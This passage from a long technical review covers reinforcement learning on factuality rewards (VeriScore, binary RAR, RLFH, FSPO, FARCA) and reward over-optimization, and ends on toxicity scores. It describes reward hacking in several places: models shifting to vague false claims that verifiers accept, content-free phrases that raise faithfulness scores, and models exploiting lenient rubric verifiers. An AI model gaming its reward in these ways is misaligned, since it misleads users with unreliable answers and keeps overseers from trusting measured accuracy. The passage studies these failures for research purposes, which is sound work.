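| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% | 77.1% | 28.3 | 34.3 | 52.8% |

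Precision improved by about 20 points or more on every benchmark, but the amount of added detail varied. LongFact and FAVA answers gained hardly any supported claims. The largest gain in supported claims was on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult, human-checked prompts, which was also the only benchmark on which GPT-4o preferred the original model. Some of the claims added there may be true but irrelevant, as in the Wildes answer.

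The model had no search engine, so it could improve only by making better use of information it had already learned. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model invented a founder and a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model left both out and added the hospital's address.

DPO achieved almost the same precision (67.8%) as the main model, but with a win rate of only 37.8%. The DPO pairs were chosen for precision, with no relevance judge, so this comparison does not show that online training protects relevance. The fairer comparison is with the reinforcement learning run that rewarded precision alone. That run still did better than DPO on precision, detail and win rate, but GPT-4o preferred the original model to both.

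No person judged any of these answers. The researchers evaluated factuality with the original VeriScore, which uses different language models from their faster version, and relevance with GPT-4o instead of the Llama judge used in training. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned to exploit one verifier's errors, but both versions of VeriScore use the same procedure and can miss the same mistakes. The researchers skipped human checking because of its cost, which they put at $4 per response. At that rate, checking 100 answers from each of the two models would have cost $800.

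### One contradiction and the reward is zero

In October 2025, Chen, Asai and colleagues proposed a simpler reward, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (binary RAR). This is the contradiction test described earlier, which scores a whole response 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

The argument for binary RAR is that partial credit gives a model too many ways to raise its score without correcting its errors. A precision score rises if a response adds true but irrelevant facts, or replaces a specific statement with an obvious one. A change of style can also raise the score by changing which claims the metric extracts. Under binary RAR, no number of true statements can make up for one contradiction, so padding a flawed answer does not raise its reward.

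*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) describes a problem with any reward of this kind. A model that rarely succeeds gets 0 for most of its answers and learns nothing from them, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to change. If one answer in twenty contained no contradiction and GRPO sampled four answers per prompt, 81% of groups would consist entirely of zeros, and every advantage in those groups would also be zero.

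Binary RAR partly avoids this problem, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and scores 1. Chen, Asai and colleagues started with Qwen3 models that could already express uncertainty, so training had some successful responses to reinforce. But a model that always abstained would also get a perfect reward, and only the KL penalty discourages this.

### Three answers under three rewards

Suppose a model gives three answers to the same question. The table shows each answer's plain precision, the sum of the first two terms of Meta's reward (with λ = 0.1 and natural logarithms), and the binary reward if the evidence contradicts every unsupported claim.

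| Answer | Precision | Meta's first two terms | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim, supported | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 12 claims, 9 supported | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 50 claims, 40 supported | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0 |

A model trained on precision learns to give the answer with a single safe claim. Meta's reward terms favor the longest answer, even though it has ten unsupported claims. The binary reward also favors the single claim, and it scores an answer with three errors the same as one with ten.

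The difference is clearer when the model is deciding whether to add one more claim to the longest answer. Under precision, the addition raises the expected reward if the claim has more than an 80% chance of being supported. Under Meta's two terms, a chance of about 70% is enough. Under the binary reward, another claim can never raise the reward, and the model keeps the detail it already has only because of the KL penalty.

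Without the detail term (λ = 0), Meta's reward would still rank the longest answer first. The three answers would score 0.50, 0.69 and 0.78, because the extra 1 in the denominator lowers the score most when there are few claims. This may explain why the version that Meta's paper labels as precision alone did not shorten answers.

The relevance term adds 0.1 to an answer that wins its comparison. Going from 9 supported claims to 40 adds 0.14 through the detail term alone when λ is 0.1, but only 0.014 when λ is 0.01. In Meta's experiments, the win rate fell below 50% with λ at 0.1, as one would expect if the detail term was outweighing relevance.

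The binary reward is more lenient than the table suggests, because the evidence contradicted only 9 of 144 unsupported claims in the VeriScore annotations. If that rate applied here and claims were independent, the answer with three unsupported claims would get a reward of 1 about 82% of the time, and the answer with ten about 52% of the time. A model could then learn to invent details that no retrieved page mentions.

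### Results of the binary reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on real prompts from chatbot users. They collected up to ten web pages for each prompt before training instead of searching during it, so the verifier can miss an error if those pages do not cover the subject. Checking each response in a single pass, instead of claim by claim, gave two to four times the throughput of the VeriScore reward.

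The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The long answers are biographies and descriptions of other subjects that users ask about. The short answers are to questions from two sets, PopQA and GPQA. AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge to compare chatbot answers. The last column averages ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten tests |
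|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, LLM judge of quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

In long answers, binary RAR was only three points better than VeriScore, and nearly all of that difference came from biographies. There, the rate fell from 76.2% to 45.8% with binary RAR and to 51.7% with VeriScore. On the other set, the two were almost equal, at 29.2% and 29.5%. The advantage was larger for the 4-billion-parameter model, at 37.7% with binary RAR and 46.9% with VeriScore.

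Rewarding general quality made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the LLM judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, so a model had little to gain from getting the fact right.

VeriScore training had its largest side effect on AlpacaEval, where the score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 as responses became vaguer. Training with binary RAR nearly preserved the original score. But the VeriScore baseline, as the paper describes it, had no relevance term, and Meta's experiments had already shown that a reward without this term makes a judge prefer the original model. The result is therefore a reason not to use VeriScore as the only reward, but it doesn't show that binary RAR is better than Meta's full reward.

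Short-answer questions provide the strongest evidence for binary RAR because their grades come from known correct answers instead of a claim-checking pipeline. Out of 100 PopQA questions, the original model got about 20 right and 71 wrong. After training, it got 18 right and 27 wrong, and said it did not know the other 55. When the prompt required an answer, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had learned to abstain without losing the knowledge.

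Long answers changed in a similar way. The average biography fell from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly removed errors. GPT-4.1 models extracted and verified these claims, and the study had no human evaluation.

The side effects depended on the KL penalty. In one test, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers with a coefficient of 0.001 but not with 0.003. The researchers still used 0.001 for the main run with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for the smaller one, so a safe value for one model may be too low for another. They also stopped training early when general ability dropped, which limited the damage that could appear in the results.

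Three variations showed that neither a binary scale nor checking only for contradictions was enough by itself to produce the benefit. Turning VeriScore into a binary reward with a cut-off of 0.5 still made answers less useful. Scoring the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict led the model to write facts that were less relevant. Asking the verifier for a rating from 0 to 10 led the model to adopt styles that the verifier rated more highly.

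### Rewards for statements and reasoning steps

All these rewards give one number to a whole response. If a biography correctly calls Alan Turing a mathematician but wrongly calls him American, training makes both statements more likely or both less likely. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) presents RLFH, a method that rewards each statement separately. It would penalize only the statement about Turing's nationality.

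The model being trained also judges its own responses. It splits each response into statements, compares them with Wikipedia passages and labels each one correct, wrong or unverifiable. Hedged statements that are correct or wrong get separate labels. The model also rates how informative each statement is from 1 to 5. More informative statements affect the reward more, and another term penalizes sentences with little information, so that the model does not benefit from refusing to answer or writing a single line.

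Wen and colleagues compared this with giving the same feedback to whole sentences or whole responses. The table shows average FActScores over three datasets, with Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier.

| Reward given to | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| Whole response | 0.651 | 0.647 |
| Each sentence | 0.655 | 0.669 |
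| Each statement | 0.668 | 0.686 |

Smaller units improved scores modestly on both models, partly through more caution. Qwen answered 73% of biography requests before training and 59% afterwards. Its average number of correct facts fell from 20.9 to 17.5, while errors fell from 23.1 to 15.5.

Wen and colleagues warn that a model that judges itself might make errors and then approve them. The Wikipedia passages offer some protection, since the judge does not have to rely on memory. Self-judging brought little measurable benefit. With Qwen, using a fixed copy of the original model as the judge worked equally well, and with Llama, the best outside judge scored 0.679, compared with 0.686 for self-judging.

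Li and Ng's method, FSPO, applies a similar idea to the chain of thought. An LLM gives each reasoning sentence +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither. FSPO adds the average of these scores to a reward for getting the final answer right. It also adjusts GRPO, which would normally give every word in a response the same advantage. Suppose a response has an advantage of −0.8 because its final answer is wrong. A sentence that the evidence supports gets +0.8 instead, so training still reinforces it. Similarly, a contradicted sentence in a successful response gets a negative advantage instead of a positive one.

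Reversing the sign makes a verifier's mistake more harmful, because training then pushes the model in the wrong direction. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this risk in *FARCA* by estimating how reliable each verdict is. They remove the sentence in the evidence that is most similar to the claim and run the verifier again. If the score changes a lot, the verdict probably depended on that evidence, but if it hardly changes, the verifier may have relied mainly on the claim's wording.

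For example, suppose the verifier scores a claim at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score drops to 0.3 without the key sentence, FARCA gives the verdict a weight of 0.99. If it drops only to 0.88, the weight is 0.35. The weight determines how much the verdict can change the advantage of the words that express the claim. In a pilot study with human labels, three verifiers were more accurate on claims whose scores depended more on the evidence.

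However, FARCA is likely to correct contradictions more strongly than fabrications. If nothing in the evidence mentions the claim, removing a sentence changes little, and the weight falls to about 0.31 even when the verifier is right to reject the claim.

Xie and colleagues tested FARCA on two 3-billion-parameter models. With Qwen2.5, FARCA averaged 25.4 on four tests of factual accuracy, compared with 23.2 for GRPO that rewarded only the format and the final answer. Removing the reliability weights lowered FARCA's average to 24.4. FSPO averaged 20.0 on the same tests, although Li and Ng had reported that it reduced factual errors in larger models.

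FARCA's developers made these comparisons, running the competing methods themselves and using GPT-4o to grade the answers. FARCA also scored 63.2 on one mathematics test, ten points higher than GRPO alone. That gain needs explaining, because FARCA used its factual signal only on knowledge questions and trained on mathematics with ordinary GRPO. If the runs differed in some other way, that difference may have contributed to the factual gains too.

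### Both rewards as baselines

The May 2026 paper *Only Say What You Know* compares the VeriScore reward and binary RAR with a method that does not use reinforcement learning on a factuality score. In this method, VeriScore checks each step in a model's chain of thought, and the researchers label the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or tone down anything that depends on an unreliable step. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to label its own reasoning and leave the doubtful parts out of its answer. Smaller models also learn from a larger one trained this way.

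The results are average F1 scores from VeriScore on five benchmarks, before the extra training from a larger model:

| Model | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Labelled reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
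| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The two rewards produced results within a point of each other on every model. Both improved Llama by more than six points but barely improved the two smaller Qwen models. Chen, Asai and colleagues, however, reported large reductions in unsupported claims for Qwen3 models of the same sizes.

The choice of metric may explain part of this conflict. F1 includes recall, so a model that makes fewer errors but also fewer correct claims can get the same score. A competing team also reran the baselines, and may not have tuned them as carefully as its own method. The team's method had a further advantage because VeriScore supplied both its training labels and the final scores.

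## Why can a metric that matched people before training mislead after it?

A validation study measures how often a metric is right about one collection of texts. Training with that metric as the reward then changes the model so that it produces different texts, which score higher. Some of them score well because they are more accurate, and others because they contain errors that the metric tends to miss.

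### A worked example with 1,000 claims

Suppose a model's answers contain 1,000 claims, of which 700 are true, and a metric accepts 95% of the true ones. An ordinary false claim, such as a wrong publication date, conflicts with the evidence, so the metric accepts only 5% of these. A vague false claim, such as "the book attracted little notice at first", seldom conflicts with any single search result, and the metric accepts 60% of these. With these invented rates, the counts before and after training might be:

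| Claims | Before: written | Before: accepted | After: written | After: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 700 | 665 | 700 | 665 |
| False, ordinary | 290 | 14.5 | 100 | 5 |
| False, vague | 10 | 6 | 200 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 685.5 | 1,000 | 790 |

Before training, the metric accepts 68.6% of the claims and classifies 94.5% correctly. Cohen's kappa is 0.87, which would look excellent in a validation study. After training, the metric accepts 79% and classifies 84% correctly, and kappa has fallen to 0.58. The model has replaced 190 ordinary false claims with vague false ones, while the share of true claims is still 70%. The metric has not changed, but its false-positive rate has risen from 6.8% to 41.7%.

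In this example, the model doesn't need to plan to fool the metric. If two sampled biographies are identical except that one gives a wrong date and the other makes a vague false claim, the vague one usually scores higher, and training makes it more likely. Stating the correct date would score higher still, because it would raise the chance of acceptance from 5% to 95%. But a model that never learned the date can't reliably state it, whereas it can always be vague.

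Knowing the metric's error rates on ordinary text does not solve the problem. A developer could use those rates to estimate the share of true claims from the share the metric accepts. This correctly gives 70% before training, but the same calculation gives an incorrect 82% afterwards.

A larger validation study helps only if it includes enough of the kinds of claims that training will make more common. If 1% of claims in ordinary text are vague and false, a sample of 100 claims has a 37% chance of containing none. The 320 claims that annotators labelled for VeriScore would contain about three, too few to tell whether the metric accepts 60% of them or 10%.

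The arithmetic shows that training can have this effect, but doesn't have to. When Roit and colleagues trained a summarizer on an entailment score, the gap between the score and the human ratings hardly changed. In FactTune, the gap on medical answers changed by almost ten points. A metric can also mislead even when it accepts no false claims. Chen and colleagues at Meta had to design their reward to discourage short or irrelevant answers, and Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in the output of reproduced models. The mix of texts matters for toxicity classifiers too, because after detoxification a larger share of the texts they flag are false alarms.

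### Over-optimization

Quantitative study of this problem began with reward models for general quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure how true quality changes as a language model optimizes an imperfect score. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored its responses with the gold model.

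They used two optimization methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the language model. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. If the starting model's gold score is set to zero, the gold score at distance $d$ is approximately

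$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

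For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so each distance $d$ can be converted into a number of samples. With invented constants of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2$, which means choosing the best of about 147 responses, and the gain there is 1.0. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses reduces the gain to 0.66, even though the winning response has a higher proxy score. In the reinforcement learning formula, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

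Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted. They chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the language model could optimize them further before quality fell. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked or the gap between proxy and gold scores.

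In this setup, the KL penalty did little more than stopping training early would have done. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, but it is still a reason to measure quality throughout a run instead of relying on a penalty to preserve it.

### Why quality stops rising and then falls

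Random error alone can't explain the fall. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Among responses with a score of $s$, the average true quality is

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better, and the other point is luck. Higher-scoring responses are still better on average, so optimizing for a metric with this kind of error would improve responses less than the scores suggest, but would not make them worse.

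Quality can fall only if its relationship to the score changes as the responses change. Gao and colleagues think this is mainly what happened in their experiments. For example, longer answers might always be better among the ordinary responses a proxy learns from. The proxy then gives high scores to answers far longer than any in its training data, where extra length no longer helps. Vague claims caused a similar problem in the earlier example. They were too rare in ordinary text to do much harm until training favored them and made them common.

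Gao and colleagues inferred this explanation from the shape of the curves and did not test it separately. They also did not expect their models to be able to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they caution that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

The experiments are also limited because their gold standard was itself a model. They measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from people. If a confident but wrong answer would impress a person, a perfect model of that person's preferences would also score it highly.

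The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also describe only the reward models in the study. A factuality metric looks up evidence for each new claim, so it may lose less accuracy on unfamiliar text than a reward model that relies on patterns in its training data. To estimate equivalent constants for VeriScore, a developer would need to score responses from several points in training with a more trustworthy measure than VeriScore.

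### What later work confirmed and changed

FactTune and FLAME used DPO, which has no separate reward model during training, but over-optimization can still occur. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. Matching the lengths of preference pairs is a different precaution, but given this result, it may not be enough either.

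Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. For a proxy trained on $M$ comparisons and a model allowed to move a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

The smaller of $K$ and $\log M$ sets the limit. If $K$ is well below $\log M$, the model could safely move further. If $K$ is well above it, moving further brings no more real improvement and risks making the model worse. More data helps slowly because of the logarithm, so going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 25%.

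Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$, the number of comparisons, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and took the highest gold score that each proxy could reach by selecting among up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of $M$ explained 99.2% of the variation, a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained 57.1%. The evidence for slow growth in this case is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root, although statistical tests did favor the square root for the two larger proxies. They selected or reweighted existing responses, never trained the language model, and left tests with human preferences to future work.

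*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) extends this kind of study to LLM judges, which supply the preferences for repeated rounds of DPO. Its gold standard is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories, and the judges come from the same model family. A check with another, larger judge used 40 prompts from each of two settings and was inconclusive. No part of the study involved human evaluation.

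*Better Call Reward*, a study of legal reasoning, has a firmer standard because its questions have known answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model with GRPO and measured its accuracy on 84 held-out questions early in the run:

| Training step | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The correlation between the reward and true correctness stayed near zero throughout training. By the end, the model's answers to a separate set of 320 questions were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously gotten wrong. Because the reward was poor almost from the start, this result shows how far a score and accuracy can diverge but provides little evidence about metrics that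 start with good agreement.

One common remedy is to combine several reward models, so that a response has to score well on all of them. According to the review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), such ensembles reduce over-optimization but do not remove it, as one would expect if the models share some mistakes.

The other remedy is to collect new human feedback during training and update the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount, so each additional round helps less. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports diminishing gains from repeated updates. It warns that a judge with better reasoning is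 not necessarily a more robust reward.

These findings don't give a general rule for how much training on a metric is safe. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that studies of reward hacking differ too much in their tasks and measures to support a single formula, though they do point to common kinds of failure. For factuality metrics, the more useful evidence shows which features of a text change its score without changing its accuracy.

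### What changes a factuality score

Ramprasad and Wallace looked for such features in six faithfulness metrics: QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, a GPT-4o-mini judge, and UniEval, which uses a trained model to answer yes-or-no questions about a summary's quality.

They first trained a small neural network to predict human labels from superficial features only, such as how many words a summary shares with its source. They called a summary easy if the network was confidently right about it, hard if the network was confidently wrong, and medium otherwise. All six metrics did best on easy summaries and considerably worse on hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply even on medium summaries, while the other four dropped less.

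This suggests that the metrics rely partly on superficial features, which a summarizer can learn to produce. But the test somewhat exaggerates the problem. The hard group consists of the summaries whose human labels contradict the superficial features, so it also includes summaries that people labelled wrongly, and a perfect metric would appear to fail on those.

Ramprasad and Wallace avoided this difficulty by changing one summary at a time. They took unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with as few edits as possible, and compared each correction with harmless changes to the original, such as paraphrases written by GPT-4. A good metric should score the corrected version higher than the original and the paraphrase about the same as the original.

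Only the GPT-4o-mini judge did this consistently. QuestEval's scores did not improve meaningfully after corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to sentences rewritten with a negation, even when the meaning stayed the same. GPT-4 may have introduced a few real errors when rewriting, though Ramprasad and Wallace believe this was rare.

For the four metrics other than QuestEval and the judge, adding a random sentence from the source to an unfaithful summary often raised its score as much as correcting it did. This is partly an effect of averaging over sentences, as in the earlier SummaC example. The higher average correctly describes the summary, but when it is used as a reward, a model gains as much from copying a sentence as from fixing an error, and copying is easier.

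### Additions with no content

Ramprasad and Wallace also tried short additions that, unlike a supported sentence, contained no information. They found one by looking for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries, and wrote another that states that the summary is faithful.

When these phrases replaced a summary, they scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding one to the end of a real summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as a factual correction did. The increase was often larger than the score gap between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones. The GPT-4o-mini judge's scores hardly changed.

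In a hand-picked example, MiniCheck's score for an unsupported claim rose from 0.005 to 0.49. That is just below MiniCheck's cut-off, so the verdict would not have changed. But a developer who used the score itself as a reward would have given the model almost half a point for an unsupported claim. A threshold gives some protection against this, though it also ignores real improvements that do not cross it.

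If summarizers don't write such phrases, a metric used only to evaluate ordinary summaries may not need to handle them. A metric used as a reward does, because a model in training can generate unusual text and is rewarded when that text scores higher. However, Ramprasad and Wallace added the phrases themselves and did not train a model, so their experiment does not show how quickly a model would learn to use them, or whether a KL penalty would prevent it.

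### The judge that relied on its own knowledge

Ramprasad and Wallace found the GPT-4o-mini judge the most robust of the six metrics overall, but it was weaker when the source contradicted its training data. They tested this with claims from Wikipedia, altered versions of those claims, and documents rewritten to agree with the altered claims.

With an ordinary document, the judge should score the true claim higher than the altered one, and it failed to in only 0.2% of cases. A rewritten document supports the altered claim instead, but the judge scored the true but unsupported claim higher in about 3% of cases. The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported claims was also smaller with rewritten documents.

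An error rate of 3% is low, and rewritten encyclopedia articles are an unusual kind of source. Such errors might matter more for fiction, disputed claims or recent changes. For example, if a news article reports on a company's new chief executive, a summary that names the previous one is unfaithful, but a judge relying on older knowledge might score it above a faithful one. Training on that judge's scores could then teach the summarizer to replace news with outdated facts.

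### What happens to the other metrics

Because one metric can mislead, a developer can check the trained model with another. In *X-FACTOR*, Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues (2022) tested how far an improvement on one factuality metric carries over to others. They generated ten summaries of each BBC article with the summarization model Pegasus and kept the one with the highest score on a given metric. They then scored the chosen summaries on every metric.

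The table shows four of the seven metrics. FactCC is the entailment metric from the FRANK study. CTC measures how well a summary's content lines up with the article, and FactGraph compares both their words and graphs of their meanings.

| Summary chosen by | SummaC | CTC | FactCC | FactGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 22.9 | 78.6 | 32.6 | 19.3 |
| SummaC | 24.1 | 78.4 | 33.4 | 21.1 |
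| CTC | 23.3 | 81.9 | 29.5 | 19.6 |
| FactCC | 23.0 | 78.5 | 45.1 | 20.0 |
| FactGraph | 23.4 | 79.2 | 36.9 | 25.2 |

Selecting by FactCC raised the FactCC score by 12.5 points but changed the other three scores by less than one point, so a developer who looked only at FactCC would not see how little the other scores changed. Selecting by CTC lowered the FactCC score by three points. FactGraph was a better guide, since selecting by it raised all four scores.

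Chaudhury and colleagues read their results more favorably, as evidence that optimizing one factuality metric tends to improve others. That reading better fits their results on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where selecting by any of these four metrics raised the other three, although each metric's highest score still came from selecting by that metric. For example, selecting by FactCC raised the FactCC score by 22.6 points and the FactGraph score by 2.5.

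They also used metrics to filter a model's training data instead of its output. Keeping only examples with high SummaC scores improved the model's results on all four metrics in the table, but its score on ANLI, a separate entailment test, fell from 75.9 to 69.7. Even filtering by ANLI itself lowered the ANLI score, to 69.3, perhaps because only about 6,500 training examples remained.

All these metrics had matched people fairly well on existing summaries. Given one faithful and one unfaithful summary, FactCC scored the faithful one higher 84% of the time, and CTC did so 92% of the time. Yet among the BBC summaries FactCC had selected, the correlation between FactCC and CTC scores was only 0.02. The comparison is not exact, because the human labels covered a wider mix of summaries and correlations shrink when only high-scoring texts remain, but those high-scoring texts are the ones that matter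 to a developer.

No one labelled the selected summaries by hand, so the study can't show which metric was right when they disagreed. It is a useful warning if a second metric fails to improve, but even if it improves, both metrics may share a mistake, such as scoring copied sentences too highly.

### Weak and strong verifiers

A more accurate verifier should leave fewer mistakes for a model to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training copies of one model with different verifiers. The study used medical and science questions, each with a rubric listing criteria such as mentioning a particular risk. The verifier decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. The study did not test factuality metrics themselves, but this setup is close to a factuality metric that accepts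 or rejects claims. The difference is that the criteria are fixed in advance, while the claims come from the response.

The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with a panel of three leading models from different companies, which had no influence on training. They trained Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters using GRPO, and every 25 steps they examined the criteria that the verifier had newly accepted. The last row of the table gives the share of these that all three panel models rejected.

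| | Weak, medical | Weak, science | Strong, medical | Strong, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Share of all criteria wrongly accepted before training | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| New acceptances that the whole panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% | 15–21% | 19–28% |

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply, but the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose much less and then leveled off. With the strong verifier, the two rewards stayed close together. Agreement of 83% on ordinary responses had looked usable, but by the end of training the whole panel rejected about two thirds of the newly accepted medical criteria.

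Some of that rise could occur without gaming, because as a model runs out of real improvements, a larger share of new acceptances will come from the verifier's random mistakes. The reward curves are better evidence of gaming, and so are the results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

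The strong verifier made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but of the same kinds and in similar proportions. In 36% of all the mistakes, the verifier accepted a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response had implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The first kind resembles the leniency toward partly supported claims in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak verifier in much the same way.

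Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that developers can predict which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit first. Developers do this by multiplying how often the model already produces each flawed output by how often the judge accepts it.

Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a warning sign that needs no outside panel. They measured how much more probability the model assigned to its own rubric-guided responses with the rubric in the prompt than without it. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. It tracked the panel's reward closely in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's reward peaked. The weak verifier's own reward did not signal that peak.

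### When the verifier is right and the reward is wrong

Even with the strong verifier, the trained model's medical answers got worse in ways that the rubrics did not measure. When the panel models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they compared answers without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the changes were:

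| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics themselves are the cause. About 90% of their weight was on things a response should contain, and less than 9% on errors or other things it should avoid. The model's responses became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and training again with more weight on errors would test the explanation directly. Each configuration had only one training run. The panel consists of models, which may share blind spots with the verifiers, though it agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

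A factuality metric checks for false claims, so it would have caught some of these errors. But it also misses anything readers care about that its formula leaves out. In the earlier F1@20 example, the answer with the most unsupported claims would score highest even with a perfect verifier.

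## Can toxicity scores replace human ratings in training?

A toxicity score predicts how readers will react to a text, so only readers can show whether the score is right. Most researchers have used scores from Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It gives each comment a score between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service (*Bye Bye Perspective API*, 2026). Researchers have used it to filter and label training data, and then to grade the models trained on that data.

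### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. It trained its Perspective classifier to recognize such comments using human labels on text from Wikipedia, the New York Times and other sites. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) explains that the score measures how certain the classifier is that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is, so a text with a score of 0.7 is not necessarily worse than one with 0.5.

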